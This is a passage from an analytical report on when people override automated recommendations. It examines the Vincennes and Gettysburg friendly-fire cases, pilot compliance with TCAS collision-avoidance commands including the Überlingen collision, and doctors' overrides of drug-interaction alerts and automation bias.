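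With these figures, the error would have changed the decision of a captain who needed to think an attack more likely than not, but not of one prepared to fire on a one-in-three chance. The chairman apparently believed that a captain in Rogers's position could act on fairly weak evidence. He wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gun battle until somebody proved otherwise.

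A second ship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and detected Flight 655 within about a minute of take-off. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, statements from the Sides agreed with the Vincennes's tapes that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting the Mode III code. The Sides's crew did not treat it as obviously harmless, since they sent it the last warning on the international frequency. But they read its altitude correctly in the same few minutes, so a shortage of time cannot by itself explain the Vincennes's error. Unlike the Vincennes's crew, they were not exchanging fire with boats and did not have a colleague shouting that the aircraft was diving.

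### The Gettysburg's missing data

Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), which describes the Navy investigation released that December.

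The Gettysburg's crew believed the jets were cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni group whose positions the Truman's aircraft had just attacked. The Truman's group of ships had already shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. People on the Gettysburg also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, which would have made anything still flying towards the carrier suspicious.

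These expectations resemble the ones on the Vincennes, but the Gettysburg's crew had much poorer data. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the problems that investigators found:

- The IFF equipment failed intermittently, sometimes displaying old information and sometimes leaving out replies in its secure mode.
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times adds that it was down for about three hours earlier that evening.
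- The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The watch had also changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They saw the jets as unknown contacts, although investigators thought several other pieces of data should have shown that the jets were friendly.

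As with the Tornado, the lack of an IFF reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. The operators were in effect relying on the equipment to identify friendly aircraft, and it failed to do so. This is over-reliance on automation, which the Vincennes's crew hardly showed, and it is closer to an omission error than to a commission error. The press accounts of the investigation do not mention any recommendation from Aegis to fire, so on this evidence the Gettysburg's crew had no such recommendation to override.

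The investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain far more than the chairman had blamed Rogers, partly because they applied a stricter test. They judged the decision to fire against all the information available to the captain, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". The chairman had judged Rogers by what he had been told and what was in his mind at the time. Under the stricter test, Rogers would have had to answer for the altitude readout that nobody checked.

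### The doubts and the delay

Several people realised that the Gettysburg was firing at friendly aircraft. Air Force Times reports that at 23:25 UTC the strike group's legal officer noticed that a contact previously labelled a missile now had the blue symbol of a friendly track. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." According to TWZ, people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

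Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes earlier doubts in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources, so the details are less certain. By this account, one operator on the Gettysburg had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar picked up the jet again, the crew labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for others to take notice.

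Eyer also describes an automatic safeguard that can block a human decision to fire. Before a launch, the ship's missile system interrogates the target and stops the launch if it receives a valid secure reply. But a software fault sometimes delayed those replies too. If Eyer is right, the fault disabled the automatic check and hid some of the evidence people needed to make the check themselves.

The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, poor cohesion, and too little joint training. Backup here means speaking up to correct a colleague or superior and persisting until they respond. This fits Eyer's account of people who knew something important but did not get it across.

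People outside the ship could also veto the engagement. Eyer explains that the strike group's commander exercises "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own authority unless the commander stops them. This is the human equivalent of control by exception. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, who could use this power on the commander's behalf, gave no order to stop.

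Air Force Times gives no single reason for the delay. Word of a possible friendly-fire incident was spreading during those minutes, but nobody issued an order in response. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, so the staff and the ship's crew had little practice working together. Much of what the investigators concluded is blacked out in the public version. People may have waited for confirmation or assumed that somebody else was dealing with it.

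The chance to intervene was shorter than the five-minute figure suggests. The Gettysburg launched both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26, so an order given two minutes after the first report would have been too late for either jet. The rest of the delay mattered mainly because other aircraft were still in danger, including the third jet the ship had targeted.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The first conclusion is easy to accept if it includes the hours before the launch, when someone could have told the new watch about the IFF fault or checked which aircraft were still flying. Stopping the second shot would have been much harder. Within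 about a minute, the admiral or the staff would have had to hear that something was wrong, believe it, work out which ship was firing and get an order through to it.

The strike group's staff delayed and failed to veto another crew's decision. Of everything that went wrong in the two incidents, this most resembles a failure to override, but it would be misleading to count it as evidence of how people respond to a machine's recommendations, because the decision was made by people.

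The Navy found that the IFF fault was not confined to the Gettysburg or to cruisers. Officials told TWZ that they had spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown and started 15 new training initiatives.

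## Pilots who do not follow collision-avoidance commands

Airline pilots occasionally receive an automated command and have only seconds to decide whether to follow it. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, as far as the evidence shows, had no automated recommendation to override. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when it predicts a collision. Ground radar records both the command and how the aircraft then moves, so researchers can count how often pilots comply, which nobody could do for the Patriot crews.

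### How TCAS chooses a command

As Kuchar and Drumm explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), TCAS sends out a radio query every second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time its reply takes, then divides that distance by the closing speed to get the approximate time to the closest approach, called tau. Two airliners 7.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 30 seconds.

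Pilots hear "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, and can start looking for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, they receive a resolution advisory (RA) 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The RA is a spoken command such as "climb, climb", with a display of the vertical speed to fly.

The software chooses a command by projecting a climb and a descent. In each, it assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity and reaches 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft continues straight. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough, which is often just to level off. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

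On most aircraft, a command from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) takes effect only if the pilots switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. The designers left the decision with the pilots partly because TCAS cannot detect storms, terrain, aircraft without transponders or a controller's instructions.

### What the radar recordings show

Kuchar and Drumm analysed pilots' responses to climb commands around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. The software is designed for pilots to start responding within five seconds and reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. They did so in only 13 per cent of cases. In 63 per cent they responded in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent they went the opposite way.

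Later studies found higher compliance, but they also defined it differently. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories from a year of radar data over the busiest parts of Europe. Most were judged by two methods, both based on the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the command. Method A requires the speed that TCAS commanded, while Method B requires only the speed that a pilot with normal reactions could have reached by then.

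Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute when the pilot receives a command to level off. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and slows the climb at the standard rate will still be climbing at about 950 feet per minute three seconds later. Method A can count this as moving the wrong way, while Method B counts it as compliance.

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, used a looser test on 80,955 American encounters. An aircraft passed if it was moving in the commanded direction at 400 feet per minute or more within 15 seconds. An aircraft already climbing at that rate could therefore pass when commanded to climb, even if its pilot did nothing.

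| Study | Commands | Test of compliance | Complied | Went the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuchar and Drumm | Climb | Response within 5 seconds, reaching 1,500 feet per minute | 13% | 24% |
| Londner and Moss | Climb or descend | 400 feet per minute within 15 seconds | 56% | Not reported |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | Climb, descend or level off | Commanded speed at 8 seconds | 38% | 34% |
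| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method B | Climb, descend or level off | Achievable speed at 8 seconds | 55% | 1% |

The two European rows describe the same flights, so the fall from 34 per cent to 1 per cent comes entirely from the scoring method. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many responses as opposite, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends Method B. Even under Method B, compliance was poor. Pilots properly followed only about a third of commands to climb or descend. The average across all commands was higher because most were commands to level off, which pilots followed more often.

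Pilots who respond slowly or gently are still trying to obey, so their responses are not overrides. Under Method B, pilots made no clear response to 9 per cent of commands and went the wrong way in 1 per cent. The combined 10 per cent is the nearest figure to an override rate in these data, although some of those pilots may have just been late.

Pilots' own reports give a similar figure. *TCAS RA Survey* summarises a 2017 Eurocontrol questionnaire that drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries, and estimates that crews do not follow about 11 per cent of advisories. The match may be a coincidence, since the survey was voluntary and asked about the previous five years. But the match would make sense if pilots who respond too gently believe they have complied.

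### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, after errors at an air traffic control centre. Forty-three seconds before the collision, according to Kuchar and Drumm, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS commanded the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend.

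The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then strengthened its commands to "increase descent" for the DHL crew and "increase climb" for the Russian crew. About 35 seconds after the first commands, the aircraft collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died.

The controller's instruction to descend would probably have separated the Russian aircraft from the DHL aircraft if the DHL aircraft had stayed level. It became dangerous because the DHL crew was following a collision-avoidance command to descend, which was paired with a command for the Russian crew to climb.

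The vertical separation between two aircraft depends heavily on the second crew. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and receive coordinated commands 25 seconds before they would meet. If one crew descends exactly as the software assumes, its aircraft loses about 460 feet in that time.

| What the other aircraft does | Vertical separation when they meet |
|---|---|
| Climbs, as commanded | about 920 feet |
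| Stays level | about 460 feet |
| Descends at the same rate | 0 feet |

If the second crew ignores the command, the separation halves, and if it does the opposite, no separation is left. In the rule for justified reliance, this raises *J*, the loss from rejecting a correct recommendation. The second crew can't work out *J* from its own situation alone, because *J* depends on what the first crew is doing.

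TCAS can reverse its commands when a situation gets worse, but it did not do so at Überlingen. The Russian aircraft's unit had priority, so only that unit could start a reversal. Its software calculated the separation as if the Russian crew were climbing, and the result appeared adequate until the last few seconds. Giving the DHL aircraft priority would probably not have helped, because the software did not allow reversals between aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically, and these two were within that distance throughout.

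### New rules and new software

After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, stated explicitly that a resolution advisory (RA) takes precedence over a controller's instruction. IATA and Eurocontrol guidance says that pilots "shall follow the RA even if there is a conflict" between the two. The Swiss regulator, FOCA, gives the same instruction in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

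If the controller had been given precedence, both aircraft would still have descended, because the controller had told only the Russian crew to descend and the DHL crew would still have followed TCAS. TCAS can give both crews coordinated commands at the same time and update them every second.

Some crews still followed the controller after the rule changed. *TCAS RA Survey* describes an encounter over Switzerland in June 2011 in which the crew of a Hahn Air business jet received a command to climb but followed a controller's clearance to descend. The jet and a Germanwings airliner passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced managers at the company, and investigators could not explain why they had followed the clearance instead of the command.

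Engineers also changed the software so that it depended less on pilots obeying its commands. Researchers working for Eurocontrol proposed that TCAS should check whether its own aircraft was following the command and allow reversals at less than 100 feet. Kuchar and Drumm report that these changes would have triggered a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) covers a later version with new reversal logic and a change intended to prevent pilots from responding the wrong way to commands to adjust their vertical speed.

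Monitoring in Europe identified ten cases, including the Überlingen accident, in which the pilots of one aircraft went against their command, the system did not reverse its commands, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. From these, Eurocontrol estimated that such events happened more than 50 times a year in Europe and could cause a collision every four years. Ten is few cases on which to base that estimate, but they were enough to show that the designers could not treat disobedience as an isolated event.

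### Pilots' reasons for not complying

In the Eurocontrol survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45 per cent of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. In another 15 per cent, the advisory ended before the pilot could respond, and 11 per cent happened close to the ground. The survey's analysts thought that about 38 per cent of all cases might have been legitimate, but they did not accept seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason.

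American guidance is more permissive. Londner and Moss explain that US crews may decline to respond if they have definitely identified the aircraft that caused the advisory and can stay safely clear of it. According to guidance that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

This discretion is easiest to justify on approaches to parallel runways in clear weather. Controllers may let pilots keep their own distance from the aircraft beside them, but TCAS has no information about that arrangement and may still issue a command. Following a command to climb means abandoning the landing. In Londner and Moss's data, pilots complied with 45 per cent of commands on parallel approaches and 62 per cent elsewhere. They complied with only 7 per cent of commands on parallel approaches that required them to reverse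 their vertical direction.

Many commands are unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis finding that 51 per cent of American advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. When compliance is low, many of the refusals may therefore be harmless, and some may even be sensible.

But a pilot who can see another aircraft may be looking at the wrong one, and cannot see what command its crew has received. In November 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 continued to descend despite a command to climb. Its crew reported keeping the other aircraft, a Thomas Cook 757, in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew had obeyed its own command to descend. Because the Finnair aircraft was also descending, TCAS reversed that command to a climb, and the Thomas Cook crew had to fly a second emergency manoeuvre.

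In 84 per cent of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski studied, only one aircraft received an advisory. This weakens the argument from Überlingen, where both aircraft received coordinated commands. But an aircraft without TCAS can also move unexpectedly. Near Boston in April 2005, a pilot obeyed a command to descend while the other aircraft, which had no TCAS, also began descending, presumably because its pilot had seen the danger and was trying to avoid it. The aircraft came within 0.3 nautical miles horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

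Experience does little to correct a pilot who overrides too readily. Michalski and Drozdowski's data contain about one initial advisory for every 7,000 flight hours, and Kuchar and Drumm put the rate of mid-air collisions at one per 100 million hours. These figures come from different periods and regions, but together they suggest roughly 14,000 advisories for every collision. Nearly every pilot who ignores an advisory will land safely and may conclude that the decision was right.

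Advisories this rare are unlikely to cause the alert fatigue seen in doctors, who face warnings all day, but a pilot can still lose trust in TCAS after a few that seem pointless. An aircraft climbing fast towards its assigned altitude can trigger an advisory because TCAS does not receive data showing that it is about to level off. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an Airbus speaker who said that two such simple situations produced more than half of all advisories in Europe. To avoid such advisories, newer Airbus aircraft automatically slow their climb or descent when the first traffic warning sounds, which can prevent the command.

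It is hard to establish whether pilots comply more when the danger is real. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters. In about a fifth of them, weighted by how common each type is, the first command was to climb or descend. They estimated how likely pilots were to respond in each of these encounters and assumed that pilots complied in all the others. Within the first group, encounters with below-average compliance accounted for more of the collision risk than the rest, so using a single average rate made TCAS look safer than it was. However, they had estimated compliance from mostly safe encounters, and pilots who ignored an advisory when there was no danger might well obey one when another aircraft was dangerously close.

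Simulator studies avoid some of these difficulties because researchers control the traffic. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, had airline pilots fly in a simulated stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgement. On average, pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of the time a command was active, but they complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. A training programme helped, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. An earlier simulator study of parallel approaches, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997), found that pilots agreed with alerts more often when the display matched the logic behind the alerts.

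### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus has also connected TCAS to the autopilot, so that the aircraft can fly the manoeuvre itself. Pilots can still take over at any time, but a pilot who does nothing now complies by default. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews of A350s and A380s left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of advisories, and takes this as a sign of their confidence in the function. However, the figure could be this high without any great confidence, because leaving the autopilot on is now the default. The other 9 per cent were not necessarily overrides either, because a pilot may switch off the autopilot and follow the command by hand.

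How much safety automatic responses add depends mainly on whether they change the behaviour of pilots who would otherwise ignore commands. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study for the EU's air traffic research programme, tested this in simulations. It measured the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the collision-avoidance system TCAS divided by the probability without it. The baseline assumed that 20 per cent of pilots ignored their commands and the rest responded perfectly.

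| Simulated response | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Pilots fly the manoeuvre, 20 per cent ignore it | 32.3% |
| Autopilot responds after 4 seconds, but the same pilots still refuse | 30.9% |
| Autopilot responds after 4 seconds on every aircraft | 12.5% |
| Autopilot responds after 7 seconds, but the same pilots still refuse | 38.6% |

When the autopilot responded in four seconds, it removed about three-fifths of the remaining risk if every crew accepted the automatic manoeuvre, but hardly any if the crews who did not follow commands also switched it off. When it took seven seconds, the risk ratio fell to 22.9 per cent if every crew accepted the manoeuvre, but was worse than the baseline if those same crews refused it. The radar data suggest that real pilots respond less well than the simulated ones, in which case the benefit would be larger.

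The pilot still has to decide when to disconnect the automation, and *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* treats that decision as central to how well automatic execution works. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, automatic execution increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which an aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. Pilots may have mistaken these climbs for malfunctions, because even a correct one first takes the aircraft towards the altitude of the aircraft it is avoiding.

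## Clinical alerts that doctors usually reject

Some doctors who order drugs by computer see several warnings a day, and in most hospitals they override the large majority. Airline pilots, by comparison, can fly for thousands of hours without receiving a collision-avoidance command. Hospital charts also let reviewers judge afterwards whether a doctor was right to override a warning, which is seldom possible after a missile launch.

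### From prescription to warning

When a doctor enters an order, software compares it with the patient's record and a database of drug hazards. It looks for recorded allergies, other drugs that interact with the new one, unusual doses, duplicate prescriptions, and risks linked to age or poor kidney function. If it finds any of these, an alert box appears on the screen, often as the doctor signs the order.

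Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a typical prescribing alert for an experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. The alert described the problem, linked to a drug reference, and let the user either remove the drug or override the alert and give a reason. At the American teaching hospital that Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018) studied in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, doctors could override an alert without explanation or pick one of six reasons, such as "Will monitor" or "Patient tolerated before".

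Most logs record an override whenever a doctor goes ahead with an order despite an alert, whether the doctor weighed the risk and arranged extra blood tests or closed the alert without reading it. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors give, but choosing it doesn't order a test, so the log can't show whether anyone monitored the patient.

### Override rates in 23 studies

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with data from 2000 to 2017. Average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. They usually agreed, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. High agreement means they applied the criteria consistently,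 but the criteria could still be wrong.

The lowest and highest appropriateness figures come from different kinds of alert. The 29.4 per cent is from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), which studied only warnings about drugs that can harm weak kidneys. The 100 per cent is from outpatient warnings about severe allergies. The review gives no appropriateness figure for eight of the 23 studies.

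Some of the review's other figures don't match the studies behind them. It gives 46.2 per cent as the override rate in a large inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, but that study's abstract reports 73.3 per cent. The abstract's figure covers three kinds of alert and the review's may cover six, but the review doesn't explain the difference. It also lists 66 per cent as the override rate in Rehr and colleagues' study, but that figure is the share of overrides judged appropriate. The review gives 63.4 per cent as its lowest appropriateness figure for allergy alerts, but its own table lists that figure as an override rate.

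The most misleading number is the 0 per cent given as the lowest rate of appropriate overrides for drug interactions. It is based on 15 overrides, all of which doctors had labelled "Inaccurate warning". Rehr and colleagues chose that label to see whether it would help them find bad alerts. Doctors used it for only 1 per cent of the 26,501 overrides in the study period.

The table below uses the review's results for individual studies. It leaves out those 15 overrides and adds a lower figure for kidney alerts from Nanji and colleagues' abstract.

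| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 12–84% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 2–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors are most clearly right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. PSNet (2019), the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which doctors overrode 81 per cent of warnings for inpatients and 77 per cent for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged over 96 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Whether doctors are right to override alerts about drug interactions, kidney function and age depends heavily on the hospital and its software.

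Later studies have not found lower override rates. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) found rates of 55 to 98 per cent in 34 studies of interaction alerts. The largest study covered about 3.1 million alerts at ten American sites, where doctors overrode 91 per cent. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* used data from 2019 to 2021 and found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe.

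### Two hospital studies in detail

Nanji and colleagues examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital, in a study that PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises. Doctors overrode 73.3 per cent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. A physician and a pharmacist assessed the overrides against criteria drawn from guidelines and earlier research, and found about 60 per cent appropriate. They judged 98 per cent of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5 per cent for allergy alerts, but only 26.4 per cent for suggestions based on age and 2.2 per cent for those based on kidney function.

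Interaction alerts fell in between, with 62 per cent of the reviewed overrides judged appropriate. Doctors overrode 25,616 of these alerts, so if the reviewed cases were typical, roughly 9,700 of the overrides were inappropriate. The study did not track how many patients were harmed.

Wong and colleagues followed patients in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital between July 2016 and April 2017. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 88.5 per cent of 24,231 alerts. The researchers selected 2,448 overrides of alerts they considered clinically important. Two pharmacists independently judged whether each override was appropriate, using criteria set beforehand, and a physician settled any remaining disagreements. The reviewers judged 81.6 per cent of these overrides appropriate.

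In many of the appropriate overrides, the patient's record or the software was wrong. Paracetamol was the drug that most often matched a recorded allergy, but in nine out of ten cases the patient's allergy was to a product combining paracetamol with another drug, such as oxycodone. When a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the software warned of an interaction because it still counted the old one as active.

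Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 of these led to a definite or possible injury. Reviewers decided which injuries the drug might have caused without knowing whether the override had been judged appropriate. They found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

Inappropriate overrides were probably more dangerous, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Wong and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.14, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.63 to 7.71, but by the usual formula, 56 events can't give an interval narrower than about 3.6 to 10.4. Poly and colleagues reproduce the injury rates for the separate types of alert, and these don't average out to 2.74 either. Still, every type shows more injuries after inappropriate overrides.

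Most of the injuries were also hard to attribute to the drug. Only four were definitely caused by it, and 36 were abnormal heart tracings, which indicate a higher risk of dangerous heart rhythms. One patient died after a cardiac arrest that may have been related to an override. That patient's tracing had been abnormal on admission, and two of the three drugs that could have made it worse were new.

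### How many valid warnings doctors rejected

The doctors in intensive care were right in 81.6 per cent of their overrides, but this figure alone does not show that they handled alerts well, because it does not measure what share of valid warnings they rejected.

If the reviewed overrides were typical of all 24,231 alerts, doctors would have overridden 885 of every 1,000 alerts, of which 722 were irrelevant and 163 were valid. They accepted the other 115, and nobody checked whether those were valid. An irrelevant alert counts as a wrong recommendation here, so rejecting one is a catch, and rejecting a valid alert is a false override.

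| If the 115 accepted alerts were | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| All valid | 100% | 59% |
| Valid as often as the overridden ones | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| All irrelevant | 86% | 100% |

In the best case, doctors rejected every irrelevant alert but also 59 per cent of the valid ones. In the middle row, four-fifths of their overrides were appropriate, yet they did no better than someone clicking at random, like Ben in the earlier example. Most alerts were irrelevant, so most overrides would be appropriate however the doctors chose them. A high share of appropriate overrides therefore doesn't show that doctors can tell valid alerts from irrelevant ones. The alerts that Wong and colleagues reviewed were not a random sample, so the true figures could differ.

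*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, using 2019 and 2020 data on patients triaged on Korea's emergency scale. It covered 200 overridden and 182 accepted alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. Only 28 of the 382 alerts, or 7.3 per cent, were clinically relevant. At least 154 of the 182 accepted alerts were therefore irrelevant, even if all 28 relevant ones were among them. Doctors who reject most warnings can also accept many that they should have rejected.

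### Alert fatigue and other explanations

Alert fatigue, meaning declining attention to warnings after many irrelevant ones, is the usual explanation for high override rates, but researchers seldom measure it. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined in 2026, only one gave a definition that could be used to detect it, and that review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. The number of alerts is a possible cause of fatigue, so counting alerts can't show whether doctors became less attentive.

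Besides fatigue, high override rates could arise because most alerts are irrelevant, because their wording is unclear about what matters, or because doctors have information about the patient that the software lacks. If fatigue is the cause, doctors should respond worse as alerts accumulate, whatever the alerts are about. If the cause is irrelevance, they should reject the first alert as readily as the thousandth. If it is wording, they should misjudge some kinds of alert much more than others.

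Most of the overrides in the Boston intensive care units happened because the alerts were irrelevant. In May 2015 the hospital replaced software it had built and refined itself with a commercial system, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Poly and colleagues report that doctors overrode 74 per cent of kidney alerts under the old software and 97 per cent under the new. Reviewers judged only 27 per cent of the earlier overrides appropriate, compared with 87.5 per cent of the later ones, so the override rate rose largely because the alerts got worse. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the new system concerned minerals such as potassium and magnesium, which the old software had not flagged and which Wong and colleagues considered clinically insignificant.

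In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists reached a similar view. They recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed, even though the software had classed all of those alerts as very severe.

Fatigue alone can't explain why responses differ so much between types of alert. The Boston doctors overrode 97 per cent of kidney alerts but only 2.3 per cent of warnings that a drug was unsuitable for an older patient. Ray and colleagues argue that general fatigue would produce similar override rates for every type, so large differences suggest misjudgement or poor design. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a tired doctor might learn to ignore only the kinds of alert that are usually wrong.

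The 15 interaction alerts that doctors labelled "Inaccurate warning" look more like misjudgement. The warnings were accurate, and most concerned combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors could have overridden the alerts without giving a reason, so the label suggests they had read them and disagreed. Rehr and colleagues thought the doctors may have relied on the close monitoring that intensive care provides. If so, the alerts would have needed to include a reason why monitoring was not enough.

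Doctors also contribute to bad alerts by leaving errors in patients' records. They called 48 allergy alerts inaccurate, and reviewers agreed in 40 cases. One patient's seafood allergy had been recorded as an iodine allergy, which set off a warning about a heart drug. Only one of the 48 allergy records was corrected during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the same mistaken warnings could appear again for the next doctor.

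The best direct evidence of declining attention comes from *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019), which timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. When clinics introduced a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, doctors typically kept it open for 10 seconds in the first two months. The time fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there. Doctors may have stopped thinking about the alert or just learned where to click.

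To test for alert fatigue, Ray and colleagues propose that hospitals first measure how often doctors respond appropriately to alerts, then look for a large, lasting fall in that rate that other causes, such as workload, don't explain. A single override rate can't show a fall, so most studies in this field could not have detected even severe alert fatigue.

### Trusting the system's silence

A high override rate does not rule out automation bias. Doctors who reject nine warnings in ten do not seem to give a machine's output too much weight, but they may still make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Override rates do not count these errors, because a doctor cannot override a warning that never appeared.

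A doctor can reasonably dismiss most of a system's warnings and still be reassured when it gives none. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain a serious error, and the software flags 100 prescriptions, including 16 of those 20. Then 84 per cent of its warnings are wrong, but only four of the 900 prescriptions without a warning contain an error, a risk of about 0.4 per cent compared with 2 per cent overall. The danger is that a reassured doctor stops looking for the four errors the software missed.

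Lyell and colleagues tested what happens when prescribing software misses an unsafe drug and flags a safe one. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each case included one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. Students had no alert system in a third of the cases. In another third, the system flagged the unsafe drug, and in the rest it missed that drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and asked them to always check the alerts against the drug reference, which they could use throughout.

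| Alert system | Prescribed the unsafe drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

When the system was faulty, students missed far more errors than when they had no system at all. Unlike the radiology and diagnosis experiments discussed earlier, this one included cases without automated advice, so the harm from relying on the system is clear. More complicated cases and a single interruption made no significant difference.

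Every faulty case also contained a false alarm, though, so the result does not isolate the effect of a missing alert. A student who had dealt with the false alarm may have assumed that the prescription had no other errors and stopped searching. A version of these cases with no alerts would have separated the two effects.

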